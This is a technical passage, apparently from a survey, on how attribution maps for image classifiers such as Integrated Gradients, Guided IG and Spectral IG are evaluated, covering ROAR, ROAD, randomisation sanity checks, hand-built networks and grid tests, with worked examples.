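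The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class. Rong and colleagues describe a task in which the network must tell whether an object is on the left or the right of the image. A good map marks the object, and the evaluator replaces it with a grey patch. The retrained network then uses the patch's position to classify the image, so its accuracy doesn't fall and the good map appears to have failed. Retraining makes this problem worse because the network can learn to predict the class from the patches.

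They separate this effect from the information in the remaining pixels with an identity from information theory. Let x′ be the altered image, C the class and M the mask, which records which pixels are missing. I(A; B) stands for the information that A and B share, and a vertical bar means "given". Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left side largely determines the accuracy a new network can reach. The first term on the right is the information in the surviving pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second term is the information in the mask. The third term cancels the second only if the mask is hard to see in the altered image. With a solid fill, the mask is easy to see, so the third term is close to zero and the mask's information stays in the result.

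To measure the leak, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the masks alone, without any pixel values. On CIFAR-10, the model reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients, compared with 85% for complete images. High accuracy after removal may therefore mean that the map outlined the object well.

The leak also affects how methods rank. In tests that retrained the model after replacing up to half the pixels with the average colour, the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients ranked worst of four versions when the top pixels were removed first, but best when the bottom pixels were. With ROAD's fill, which blends in the neighbouring pixels, it ranked best in both orders, ahead of plain Integrated Gradients, and the squared and variance versions ranked lowest. This nearly reverses the 2018 ranking on ImageNet. The dataset also differs, so the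 fill may not be the only cause, but the large lead of the squared maps clearly doesn't hold in general.

With ROAD's fill, retraining also made little difference to the ranking of the eight methods tested. The rank correlation between the results with and without retraining was 0.84 when the top-ranked pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the bottom-ranked pixels were. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which cuts the computation by about 99%. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes another solution, called Eval-X, which trains a single extra network on images in which each pixel is missing with a probability of 50%. This network learns to handle missing pixels but isn't trained on the masks of the maps under test, so it can't have learned to predict the class from their shapes.

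### A different network

ROAR tests maps of one network by measuring the accuracy of another. Shih and colleagues point out that its results therefore reflect the key features of the dataset more than the network being explained. This matters most for sparse maps. Suppose two pixels always have the same value, white for one class and black for the other, and the original network's score is x₁. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives (1, 0) for a white pair, which is correct because the score doesn't depend on pixel 2. When ROAR removes pixel 1, the new network learns to use pixel 2 and its accuracy is still 100%, so a perfectly faithful map gets the worst possible result.

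Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They say that when inputs are redundant, as in the rule "A or D", a random ranking can look better than the best possible one. For models that select features, they advise blanking out the inputs that the model ignores before retraining. They think deep networks don't need this step because every input can contribute to the output. They also expect that measuring accuracy repeatedly, with a larger fraction of inputs removed each time, will show a sharp drop once the last copy of a redundant feature is gone.

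A sparse map suggests that an image classifier ignores many pixels, even though every pixel can contribute. Blanking out the ignored pixels first would be the right precaution, but it requires knowing which ones they are, which is usually what the evaluator hoped to learn from the map.

Cai and colleagues retrain only the last layer of the original network, on a tenth of the training images. In one version of the test they keep the pixels with the highest attributions, and in the other they remove those with the largest absolute attributions. They compared Integrated Gradients, plain gradients and SmoothGrad on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, and only Integrated Gradients beat random pixel selection in both versions on all three datasets. On ImageNet it also did well with a ResNet-50, but with Swin-T, a vision transformer, it was almost indistinguishable from random selection in both versions.

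These results are more favourable than ROAR's, but the evaluation has its own bias. It filled the missing pixels with the same image that Integrated Gradients used as its baseline, which gives the method an advantage over methods without a baseline. Cai and colleagues also expected, on theoretical grounds, that Integrated Gradients would perform best, and they treat the agreement with that expectation as evidence for their test. This would not persuade someone who doubts the method. The failure on Swin-T is more convincing because it went against their expectation.

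### The bias towards blurred maps

Song and colleagues, who first circulated their paper in 2023 and revised it for a 2026 workshop, base their criticism on the data processing inequality. This theorem of information theory says that processing a signal can't add information about its source, unless the processing draws on the source in some other way. Let Z be the network together with the attribution method, X the image and A the map. If someone blurs the map to get Ã without looking at the image or the network, then

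I(Z; Ã | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X).

For a given image, the blurred map contains no more information about the network than the original map. If ROAR measured this information, blurring could never improve the result.

They first prove that such an improvement is possible, using an image with two pixels. Each pixel is black or white at random, and the label is the colour of pixel 1. The map is (2, 1) if Z points to pixel 1 as important and (1, 2) if it points to pixel 2, with equal probability. After the higher-scoring pixel is removed, a newly trained network has an accuracy of 50% in the first case, because the pixel that determines the label is gone, and 100% in the second. The average is 75%. If every map is replaced with (3, 2.9), the evaluator always removes pixel 1 and accuracy is always 50%. This lower accuracy is a better ROAR result, although the new map contains no information about Z.

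The example is artificial because the replacement map happens to mark the pixel that determines the label. It proves that ROAR can give a map a high score for matching the data rather than the network, but experiments are needed to show whether ordinary blurring has this effect.

Song and colleagues tested two filters on CIFAR-10, SVHN and CUB-200. They used a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one pixel and a maximum filter, which gives each pixel the largest attribution in the 3 × 3 square around it. They applied each filter to nine kinds of map, including controls, and removed 10%, 30% or 50% of the pixels, which gives 81 comparisons per filter across the three datasets. The table shows how often the filtered map led to a lower mean accuracy, which is the better result.

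| Test | Maximum filter | Gaussian blur |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 74 of 81 | 76 of 81 |
| ROAD | 76 of 81 | 78 of 81 |

The counts show the direction of the effect but not its size, and some differences were small. The effect was strongest on CUB-200. The main exception was Grad-CAM, whose maps are already so coarse that further blurring hardly changes them.

The smoothness of unprocessed maps also correlates with their ROAR results. Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring values, so it is low for a blurred map and high for a speckled one. Across the methods, a linear fit on total variation explained between 82% and 95% of the variance in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the fraction of pixels removed. Zhang and colleagues had noticed the same effect in 2021. Their fine-grained maps did slightly worse than two smoother methods on CIFAR-10, but did about as well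 after smoothing.

ROAD fills in the removed pixels differently, but the bias remains because ROAD still uses the map to choose which pixels to remove, and its fill restores isolated pixels better than large patches.

The data processing inequality alone doesn't show that a blurred map should do worse in a removal test. The inequality limits the total information in a map, but the test uses only the ranking of the pixels. If an object's pixels have attributions that are high on average but very noisy, averaging neighbours can bring more of the object into the top 10% without adding information. Song and colleagues note that the inequality doesn't determine which of the two altered images contains more information. The random rectangles are stronger evidence of a bias, because they contain no information about the network that a blur could have brought out.

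The bias also favors less sparse maps. A map of 10 × 10 pixels with a single nonzero value away from the border has a Gini index of 0.99. The maximum filter spreads that value over nine pixels, which lowers the index to 0.91, and the evaluator then removes a small patch first instead of a single pixel. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad may have succeeded in 2018 for a similar reason. Hooker and colleagues observed that using these maps seemed to remove whole objects, while using the others removed pixels spread more widely over the image.

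### What a fall in accuracy is evidence for

ROAR controls for unfamiliar images, which is why Sarpong and Commey count it among the more defensible tests of faithfulness. But the new network can still use redundant pixels, leftover negative pixels and the shape of the mask.

ROAR's firmest results are about the data. A network retrained on ImageNet photographs without the 90% of pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked highest still reached 68% accuracy, so the bright pixels of a map are not the only ones that identify the class. But the original network may still have relied on them, since it was trained on images that included them. For the same reason, we can't use ROAR to determine whether the original network ignores the blank part of a sparse map.

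A large fall in accuracy is some evidence that the original network used the removed pixels, because a well-trained classifier probably uses much of the information that the retrained network needs. The random rectangles show that a map must be compared with a control of similar shape, such as a random map blurred to the same total variation. Song and colleagues recommend reporting total variation next to ROAR results, which would help in judging recent claims. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* reports that removing half the pixels of CIFAR-10 images lowered the retrained network's accuracy to about 30%, the steepest fall of all the methods compared. That number alone doesn't show whether the method chose better pixels or produced smoother maps.

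## Randomised models and models with a known answer

ROAR tests a map of one network by training another. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) instead replace the trained classifier's weights with random values and compute the map again. If the map explains what the classifier learned, it should change a great deal. If it doesn't change much, it can't help a developer find faults in the classifier, because a network that has learned nothing produces much the same map.

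In other tests, researchers use networks for which they know which pixels can affect the score. They can then compare a map with those pixels and count how many a sparse map leaves out.

### Randomising the weights

The weight-randomisation test has four steps:

1. Compute the map of an image with the trained network.
2. Give the layer nearest the output random weights and compute the map again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random.
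4. After each stage, compare the new map with the original.

Adebayo and colleagues compare maps in several ways. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They compute this correlation once for the signed attributions and once for their absolute values. Structural similarity compares the two maps in small windows, using the average and spread of the pixel values in each map and how closely the values vary together.

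"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" reports tests on Inception v3 with ImageNet photographs, randomised in 17 stages from the top layer down, and on smaller networks with MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. With Integrated Gradients, the shape of a bird was still recognisable after several stages. The maps also still resembled the originals by structural similarity and by the rank correlation of absolute values, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals at every ReLU during the backward pass, hardly changed even when the whole network was random.

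In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. The Integrated Gradients map of a handwritten 0 still showed the digit, and mainly the signs of its values changed. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

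### Ties and signs

*Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), an earlier workshop paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, claimed that random and trained networks give similar maps. Sundararajan and Taly defended Integrated Gradients in a reply that used a small convolutional network and 50 MNIST images. The workshop paper had found a rank correlation of nearly 1 between the two networks' absolute attributions. Sundararajan and Taly traced this to the black pixels, which get zero attribution in both maps when the baseline is black.

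The size of this effect follows from the definition of rank correlation. If a fraction p of the pixels is zero in both maps and the other absolute values are unrelated, the correlation in a large image is

ρ = 3p / (3p + (1 − p)²).

ρ is 0.86 when half the pixels are zero and 0.98 when 80% are, as on a typical MNIST digit. Two unrelated networks would therefore appear to agree almost perfectly.

When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4 once the output layer was randomised. It went no lower because both maps are still multiplied by the same displacements. Multiplying the same digits by two unrelated random vectors gave an average correlation of 0.424. When they kept the signs of the attributions, the correlation fell to 0 even with the black pixels included.

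When the baseline is black, a pixel's displacement from the baseline is its brightness. Each attribution is this brightness times the pixel's average gradient, so the displacement can preserve the order of the pixels.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Average gradient, trained network | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Attribution, trained network | 2 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
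| Average gradient, random network | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| Attribution, random network | −2 | 1.5 | 0.1 |

In both networks, pixel 1 has the largest absolute attribution and pixel 3 the smallest, so the rank correlation is 1. The order of the signed attributions is reversed between the two networks, and so is the order of the absolute gradients. A map of the absolute attributions would look much the same for both networks because it mostly shows the brightness of the image.

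*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) measured this effect by running the test on an Inception network with and without the displacement. Without it, the maps looked random from the third randomised layer on, and their structural similarity to the original was almost half as high as with it. The rank correlation was near zero for both versions after the first layer. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing the two versions to see how much of a map's structure comes from the image. The version without the displacement no longer divides up the score, so it is useful as a check but can't replace the full version.

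### Edges without training

The plain gradients of an untrained network can still show part of an image's outline. Adebayo and colleagues explain this with a network that slides one small filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. A pixel's gradient depends only on which of the nearby ReLUs are active. In an evenly coloured area they are all active or all inactive, so the gradient is the same throughout. At an edge, the pattern of active ReLUs changes, and so does the gradient.

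Suppose a filter subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour in the six-pixel row (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1). Only the ReLU at the edge is active, and the score is 1. The gradient is −1 for pixel 3, 1 for pixel 4 and 0 elsewhere. With a black baseline, the Integrated Gradients map is (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0). Its Gini index is 0.83, the maximum for six pixels, although the filter was not trained.

The map is also correct for that filter. An untrained network still produces a score, and Integrated Gradients divides that score among the pixels as it would for any other network. The randomisation test is therefore weak evidence that the maps do not depend on the model, and the signed results contradict that claim. But the test does show that a clean outline on an empty background is not evidence that the network has learned anything.

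The difference between the trained and random networks is easier to see when the maps keep the signs of the attributions. In the maps that Sundararajan and Taly drew, the trained network gave whole strokes of a digit the same sign, while the random networks broke them into disjointed pieces. The sum of the attributions also approached zero as they randomised the network, but rescaling each map to its own range hid this. They say that their reply does not show that the method is trustworthy, only that the workshop paper had not shown it to be untrustworthy.

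### How much a pass or a fail means

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the images used in the test make attribution methods more likely to fail it. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map of a trained network should show the digit, and a random network's map may well show it too. The two maps then look alike because of the task rather than the attribution method.

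They designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one task, some MNIST images also contained a rectangle or an empty circle. One network learned to name the digit and another the added shape, both with 99% test accuracy. In another task, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. A ResNet18 reached about 77% accuracy on these pairs. In the examples shown, the trained networks' maps marked the relevant object, while an untrained network's maps marked both.

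Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the original test, did as well here as plain gradients. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that a careful version of the test may be too easy to distinguish between methods. They did not test Integrated Gradients. The images with a digit and a shape would suit a test of it. Both objects are brighter than a black baseline, so the displacement from the baseline could not by itself remove the irrelevant object from the map.

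Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that noise can earn a map a good result. For a window in maps A and B, structural similarity contains the product

(2μ_A·μ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂),

where μ is the average in the window, σ² the variance, σ_AB the covariance, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. If a method returned fresh random noise each time, the covariance would be about zero and the similarity very low. The method would pass easily without looking at the network at all. Binder and colleagues think that this partly explains the good results of plain gradients, which behave much like noise in deep ReLU networks. Integrated Gradients averages some of that noise away.

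They also argue that a faithful map should keep part of its structure. Randomisation starts at the output, so the early layers stay intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to a pixel, no weights above them can make the score depend on it, so the pixel should stay blank. In a ResNet, skip connections also carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores remained clearly correlated with the originals.

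Strongly active features also tend to remain influential under random weights. Suppose two equally large groups of features feed the same neuron through random, normally distributed weights, and every feature in one group is at least five times as active as any in the other. The theorem in the paper implies that when the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's total exceeds it at most about 6% of the time.

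Binder and colleagues tested maps on 1,000 ImageNet photographs by replacing the highest-ranked regions with blurred ones. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat Integrated Gradients on this test, although it does far worse under randomisation. The researchers consider the replacement test imperfect too, and its square regions may favour smoother maps. They conclude that randomisation can show whether a map responds to the weights at all, but should not be used to rank methods that pass.

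Comparing maps from trained and random weights doesn't show whether the classifier uses the blank pixels in a sparse map. A pixel can be blank in both maps because the early layers don't respond to it, in which case the classifier doesn't use it. But it can also be blank in both because it has its baseline value, and the classifier may still depend on it heavily.

### A network built by hand

Comparing a map with a known answer would settle such cases, but planting a cue in the training images does not guarantee that the network uses it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, trained a network on two images, each with one object in the centre and another near the edge. The network classified both images correctly, but when shown the objects separately, it was right every time with the edge objects and no better than chance with the central ones. A map that left the central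 object blank would therefore have been correct, but scoring it against both objects would have counted it as wrong. The experiment shows that this can happen but, with only two images, not how often.

Zhang and colleagues therefore set the weights by hand. Their main network finds the most common colour in an image:

1. The first layers check whether each pixel has exactly one of the target colours.
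2. Convolutional layers count the matches for each colour.
3. A softmax turns the counts into class probabilities.

The colour check uses only additions and ReLUs. For a whole number x, the function

I_{>i}(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. The difference I_{>N−1}(x) − I_{>N}(x) is therefore 1 only if x equals N. The network makes this comparison for the red, green and blue values, adds the three results, subtracts 2 and applies a ReLU. The outcome is 1 only if all three values match.

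The images have a dark grey background with colour values (20, 20, 20) and four patches of different colours. Within a patch, about half the pixels have the patch's colour and the rest look like background. A pixel of the winning colour has a true value of 1 because it supports the class. A pixel of another patch colour has −1 because it raises a competing count, and a background pixel has 0.

Trained networks often behave unpredictably on unfamiliar images. To imitate this, Zhang and colleagues added channels that respond to any colour other than the background and the four targets, and connected them to the counting layers at random. These channels are inactive on the test images, but a black pixel activates them.

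### Missing pixels and wrongly marked pixels

When the answer is known, a map can be checked for two kinds of error. It may mark pixels the network doesn't use, which lowers precision, or leave out pixels the network does use, which lowers recall. Viewers may be suspicious of a cluttered map, but they can't tell from a sparse map alone that a used pixel is missing.

Attributions are not simply "marked" or "unmarked", so Zhang and colleagues use soft versions of the two measures. With attributions a_j and true values g_j,

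precision = Σ|a_j·g_j| / Σ|a_j| and recall = Σ|a_j·g_j| / Σ|g_j|.

The positive attributions are first divided by the largest positive one, and the negative attributions by the absolute value of the most negative one. Precision P and recall R are then computed and combined into F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

Two maps of a four-pixel image in which the network uses only the first two pixels show what F1 conceals:

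| Map | Precision | Recall | F1 | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |

The sparse map misses a pixel the model uses and the dense map misses none, but both have the same F1, so evaluating sparse maps requires looking at recall directly.

Soft recall is sensitive to a single outlier because it divides the map by its largest value, and Integrated Gradients maps often have such outliers. Suppose a network uses 100 pixels equally, and a map gives one of them a value of 1 and the other 99 a value of 0.1 each. The recall is 0.11, although the map marks every pixel the network uses.

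Zhang and colleagues require an F1 of at least 0.5 to pass the test. Integrated Gradients failed with a black baseline but passed with the background colour as the baseline. The two baselines look almost the same to a person, but black activates the random channels, so the map gives background pixels positive or negative attributions at random. The main fault was therefore low precision, and precision was much higher with the correct baseline.

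The improvement is weaker evidence about the method than it seems, because Integrated Gradients must leave every background pixel blank when the baseline is the background colour. All the other pixels count as used if we ignore the signs. Any network, even one with random weights, would therefore get a precision of 1 on these images unless its map is blank everywhere.

In a simpler setting, the network counts white pixels on a black background and returns the remainder after dividing the count by 30. Integrated Gradients achieved near-optimal precision and recall on almost all images. Its axioms determine this result. The score depends only on the number of white pixels, so symmetry preservation gives them equal attributions, and the black pixels get zero because they match the black baseline. An image with 100 white pixels has a score of 10, so each white pixel gets 0.1. With 90 white pixels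 the score is 0, so the whole map is blank and has a recall of zero, although removing one white pixel would change the score to 29.

The colour-counting network can also be used to check the deletion and insertion tests. Integrated Gradients ranked seventh of eight methods by F1 but first on both deletion and insertion. Across all the methods, the rank correlation between F1 and insertion was only 0.02. It rose to 0.42 without the random channels, but that comparison also counted negative pixels as part of the answer, so the two correlations are not strictly comparable.

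The high ranking may be partly because Zhang and colleagues replaced pixels with black, which their main text also gives as the baseline for Integrated Gradients. This explanation is uncertain because an appendix gives the background colour as the baseline.

### Grids of photographs

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, used trained classifiers, VGG11 and ResNet18, and controlled which parts of the input could reach the output. They arranged four ImageNet photographs in a 2 × 2 grid, choosing only photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. For the class of one photograph, they measured the share of all positive attribution that fell in its cell:

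L = positive attribution in the cell / positive attribution in the whole grid.

A perfect map has L = 1, and a uniform one has L = 0.25. They ran this measurement in three settings.

| Setting | What can affect the score |
|---|---|
| GridPG | All four photographs |
| DiPart | The target photograph and, near the border, parts of its neighbours |
| DiFull | Only the target photograph |

In DiFull, each photograph in the grid passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head, so when one head's score is explained, any attribution to another cell must be wrong. The top left and bottom right cells contain different photographs of the same class. Grad-CAM at the final layer marked both, although only one could affect the score.

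Rao and colleagues applied each method at the input, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer. For the later layers, they attributed the score to the layer's activations instead of the pixels and enlarged the resulting map. On GridPG, Integrated Gradients did poorly at the input, where positive attribution was almost as likely to fall outside the target cell as inside it. It improved at later layers and was comparable to Grad-CAM at the last one. Much of Grad-CAM's usual advantage therefore comes from explaining only the end of the network, which is an easier task.

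On DiFull, Integrated Gradients located the right cell almost perfectly at every layer. At the input, this again follows from an axiom, because the gradient of a disconnected pixel is zero. The small errors at later layers came from enlarging the maps.

A low GridPG score does not prove that a map is wrong. In one grid with two breeds of dog, the second dog affected the class score for the first, so a faithful map would mark both. GridPG also counts only positive attributions, although negative ones may cancel them. If the target cell has an attribution of +10 and each of the other three cells has +8 and −8, L is 10/34, or 0.29, even though the other three photographs make no net contribution to the class score.

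The effect of blurring suggests that such cancellation matters. After Rao and colleagues smoothed the signed maps with a wide Gaussian filter, Integrated Gradients at the input did better on VGG11 than Grad-CAM at the last layer, and it also improved on ResNet18. Smoothing averages nearby values, so small-scale positive and negative attributions cancel while a consistent positive surplus remains. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), a follow-up, uses the same three settings.

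All three measure precision at the scale of a cell. A map with one positive pixel in the right photograph and nothing elsewhere gets a perfect score, even if the network used thousands of other pixels in that photograph. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't judge attributions within the target cell.

The pointing game, an older test, uses only the position of the map's maximum, which should lie on the object. *Playing the network backward* (2026) shows how much the result depends on the map's resolution. Some methods give a whole region the same value, so hundreds or thousands of pixels can share the maximum, and a common version of the test counts a success if any of them lies on the object. Picking one of the tied pixels at random removed most of the advantage of two region-based methods, LIME and KernelSHAP. Averaging every map over blocks of 16 × 16 pixels also brought the leading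 methods closer together. Like the grid tests, the pointing game doesn't penalise a map for leaving out most of the pixels a network uses.

### From built models to ordinary classifiers

Zhang and colleagues point out that a method's failure on one built network is enough to refute the claim that it works on all networks of a certain kind, but a success on one network doesn't establish that claim. Their result with the black baseline refutes the claim that Integrated Gradients with default settings is accurate for every convolutional network. It doesn't show how large the errors are on a ResNet trained on photographs.

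The hand-built colour detector also requires unusually fine steps from a path method. For a pixel of colour (255, 127, 0), with the background colour as the baseline, the three colour values along the straight path are together 362 · (1 − α) units away from the target. The detector responds only when this distance is below 1, which happens in the last 0.3% of the path. A sum with 300 evenly spaced steps samples that stretch at most once. On Inception-v3, by comparison, the average photograph reached 90% of its total rise in score by α = 0.28. Numerical error may therefore affect the two kinds of network very differently.

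The known answers also depend on the convention that a pixel is irrelevant if replacing it with background changes nothing. AttributionLab therefore gives background pixels a true value of 0, even though painting one of them in the winning colour would raise that colour's count by 1. Integrated Gradients uses the same convention when its baseline is the background, which helps to explain why it agrees so well with the known answers. Ordinary photographs have no background colour that a classifier was built to ignore, so they have no equivalent baseline.

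Tests that use trained networks and controlled inputs are closer to ordinary use, but we learn less about recall from them. In the grid tests we know which photographs can't affect the score. In the tasks by Yona and Greenfeld we know which object the network must use to be accurate, but not which of the object's pixels it uses. Zhang and colleagues point out that a network trained to recognise squares might use only the corners, and a map that showed only the corners would then be complete.

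The modified MNIST images in the Distill study described above avoid this difficulty, because the trained network relied on the corner patch and, for the digit 0, a black baseline gives every pixel in that patch zero attribution. If the network used the patch to recognise a 0, at least some of those attributions were wrong, whichever pixels it used. Recall for the planted cue was then zero, and the corner looked the same on the map as the rest of the black background.

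## Changing the path or pooling the pixels

As the corner patch showed, a map can gain or lose pixels while the network stays the same, and several methods change the map this way on purpose. Some change which images the path passes through or how the score is divided along it. Others compute the usual map and pool it over noisy copies of the photograph or over regions. A sparser map from one of these methods doesn't mean that the classifier uses fewer pixels.

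Changing the path can only change how the method divides credit among pixels for their joint effects. If the score is a sum of terms that each depend on a single pixel, every path from the same baseline gives each pixel the change in its own term, so the map stays the same.

### Guided IG: small gradients first

Kapishnikov and colleagues define the noise of a path as the total absolute attribution it collects:

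ℓ_noise = Σ_i ∫₀¹ |∂F(γ(α))/∂γ_i · dγ_i/dα| dα.

Completeness fixes the signed total, so a path with a lower ℓ_noise collects less attribution that cancels. Finding the best path would require knowing the score of every possible image. Guided IG instead takes greedy steps:

1. Start at the baseline and compute the gradient.
2. Among the pixels that have not yet reached their final values, select the 10% with the smallest absolute gradients.
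3. Move only these towards their values in the photograph, and credit each with its gradient times its change.
4. Repeat from the new image until every pixel has arrived.

A small example shows how Guided IG makes maps sparser. Suppose the score is x₁·x₂ + 0.01·x₁, the baseline is black and both pixels are white. At the start, the gradient is 0.01 for pixel 1 and 0 for pixel 2, so Guided IG moves pixel 2 first. The gradient for pixel 2 equals x₁, which is still 0, so pixel 2 turns white and receives no attribution. Pixel 1 then moves with a gradient of 1.01 and receives an attribution of 1.01. Integrated Gradients would give the two pixels 0.51 and 0.5. Guided IG therefore raises the Gini index from 0.005 to 0.5, the maximum for two pixels, but it gives pixel 2 no attribution even though setting that pixel back to black would remove 99% of the score.

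Pixels with large gradients move last, when the other pixels are in place, so they tend to collect the joint effects. Real maps become sparser under Guided IG. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) reports the Gini index of rendered maps on six ImageNet networks as 0.65 to 0.75 for Integrated Gradients and 0.79 to 0.83 for Guided IG.

Kapishnikov and colleagues first scored the maps against human annotations, treating each attribution as a prediction of whether the pixel lies on the annotated object, with 0.5 as chance. On Inception v2, Guided IG raised the score from 0.655 to 0.712, while an edge detector got 0.610. Agreement with human annotations is evidence that the maps are plausible. On the softmax information curve, which uses the classifier's own output, the gain on the same network was smaller, from 0.499 to 0.516. On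 Open Images, another set of photographs, Guided IG lowered the softmax information curve score from 0.694 to 0.634.

The path can stray far from the straight line and pass through images unlike any photograph. Anchors limit this by forcing the path to meet the straight line at evenly spaced points. With one anchor, the example above gives (0.76, 0.25) instead of (1.01, 0). With 40 anchors, the information-curve scores rose to 0.551 on Inception v2 and 0.734 on Open Images. Anchors mattered most on 165 photographs of the retina. There, Guided IG's agreement with the annotations was 0.619 without anchors, below the edge detector's 0.643, and 0.863 with 20 anchors. Integrated Gradients scored 0.833.

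Another test uses a closed path that runs from a photograph through two random images and back. Every loop has a reverse that cancels it, so Kapishnikov and colleagues take zero as the correct attribution for each pixel. Over 10,000 loops on Inception, the mean squared error of Guided IG was about a quarter of that of Integrated Gradients. But the test measures absolute error, and Guided IG picks its path to keep absolute attributions small, so it can do well here without being better at identifying the pixels that matter.

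### What is lost when the path depends on the model

Guided IG keeps completeness, both sensitivity axioms and implementation invariance, because it uses only gradients and each pixel moves in one direction. It loses linearity, however. If we add 0.02·x₂ to the score above, linearity requires pixel 2's attribution to rise by 0.02, giving a map of (1.01, 0.02). But the gradient at the start is now (0.01, 0.02), so pixel 1 moves first and the map becomes (0.01, 1.02), with nearly all the credit moved from pixel 1 to pixel 2.

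It also loses affine scale invariance, the property that changing a pixel's unit does not change its attribution. Measuring pixel 2 on a scale from 0 to 10 divides its gradient by ten, which puts it first in the order again and changes the attributions from (0.01, 1.02) back to (1.01, 0.02).

Kapishnikov and colleagues claim that Guided IG preserves symmetry for any given score. If two pixels are interchangeable and have equal values, their gradients stay equal for as long as they move together, so the method should always move them together. This requires the software to treat tied pixels alike. If it moves one of two tied pixels first for the score x₁·x₂, that pixel gets an attribution of 0 and the other gets 1.

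The 2017 argument for Integrated Gradients required more than this: a single path that treats interchangeable pixels alike whatever the score function is. Guided IG can't guarantee that, and when two pixels are only nearly interchangeable, as in x₁·x₂ + 0.01·x₁, it can give one of them all the attribution. A reader who sees one bright pixel and one blank one can't tell whether the model uses them very differently or their gradients at the baseline differ slightly.

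### Spectral IG: coarse structure first

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* avoids a path that depends on the model. Its path depends only on the photograph and the baseline. The method treats each colour channel of their difference as a matrix and applies singular value decomposition, which writes the matrix as a sum of simple layers. Each layer is a column pattern u_k times a row pattern v_k, with a strength σ_k. The strong layers mostly hold large shapes, and the weak ones hold fine texture and noise. The path adds them from strongest to weakest:

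γ(α) = x′ + Σ_k φ_k(α) · σ_k · u_k · v_kᵀ.

The factor φ_k rises from 0 to 1 over a window of length ω that begins at α = (1 − ω)(1 − σ_k/σ₁). With ω = 1, all layers rise together, which gives standard Integrated Gradients. The experiments use ω = 0.4. The decomposition adds little computation, and the method took about 16% longer per image than Integrated Gradients.

Adding the strongest layers first gives the closest approximation to the photograph for any number of layers. The paper points out that this justifies the order of the layers but doesn't show that the attributions are faithful.

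Linearity holds because the path does not depend on the model. Symmetry preservation fails, although the paper claims to keep all the guarantees of Integrated Gradients. A counterexample is a 2 × 2 image with three white pixels and a black one at the bottom right. The strongest layer alone has the values 1.17 at the top left, 0.72 at the top right and bottom left, and 0.45 at the bottom right. The second layer then corrects all four. Suppose the score is the product of the two top pixels, and the second layer starts only when the first is complete. The top left pixel then gets 0.28 and the top right 0.72. Swapping these two pixels never changes the score, and both are equally white, so Integrated Gradients gives each ½. The symmetry that the paper proves is narrower. If rotating or mirroring the image never changes the score, the map rotates or mirrors with it.

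The spectral path has a benefit on the same image. The black pixel brightens to 0.45 along the path and then darkens again, so its attribution can be nonzero. Suppose the score is the top left pixel times (1 − the bottom right pixel), so a black bottom right pixel gives the highest score. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline attributes 1 to the top left pixel and 0 to the bottom right, while the spectral path attributes 0.78 and 0.22. A row or column that is entirely black still gets zero because every layer is zero there, so the empty border of a handwritten digit would stay blank.

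On ImageNet, Spectral IG had the best insertion score on all three networks tested. On ResNet18 it scored 0.380, against 0.256 for Integrated Gradients and 0.314 for Guided IG. Its deletion score there, where lower is better, was 0.038, against 0.097 and 0.064. Less speckled maps could explain part of the insertion gain, since speckle slows the recovery of the score. But speckle should also lower the deletion score, and Spectral IG still had the lowest. This suggests that Spectral IG found better pixels, but doesn't prove it, because removing a compact patch also removes the neighbouring pixels from which a network could recover the lost information.

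Blur IG, which follows a path from a blurred copy to the sharp photograph, came close, with 0.350 and 0.038. On ResNet18 it had a higher combined score than Spectral IG for pictures of pets (0.546 against 0.521) and flowers (0.263 against 0.253). The coarse-to-fine order may therefore matter more than the decomposition. Spectral IG also led under ROAD and retraining, but both tests are biased towards smooth maps, as the experiments with blurred maps showed.

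### SIGMA: no chosen baseline

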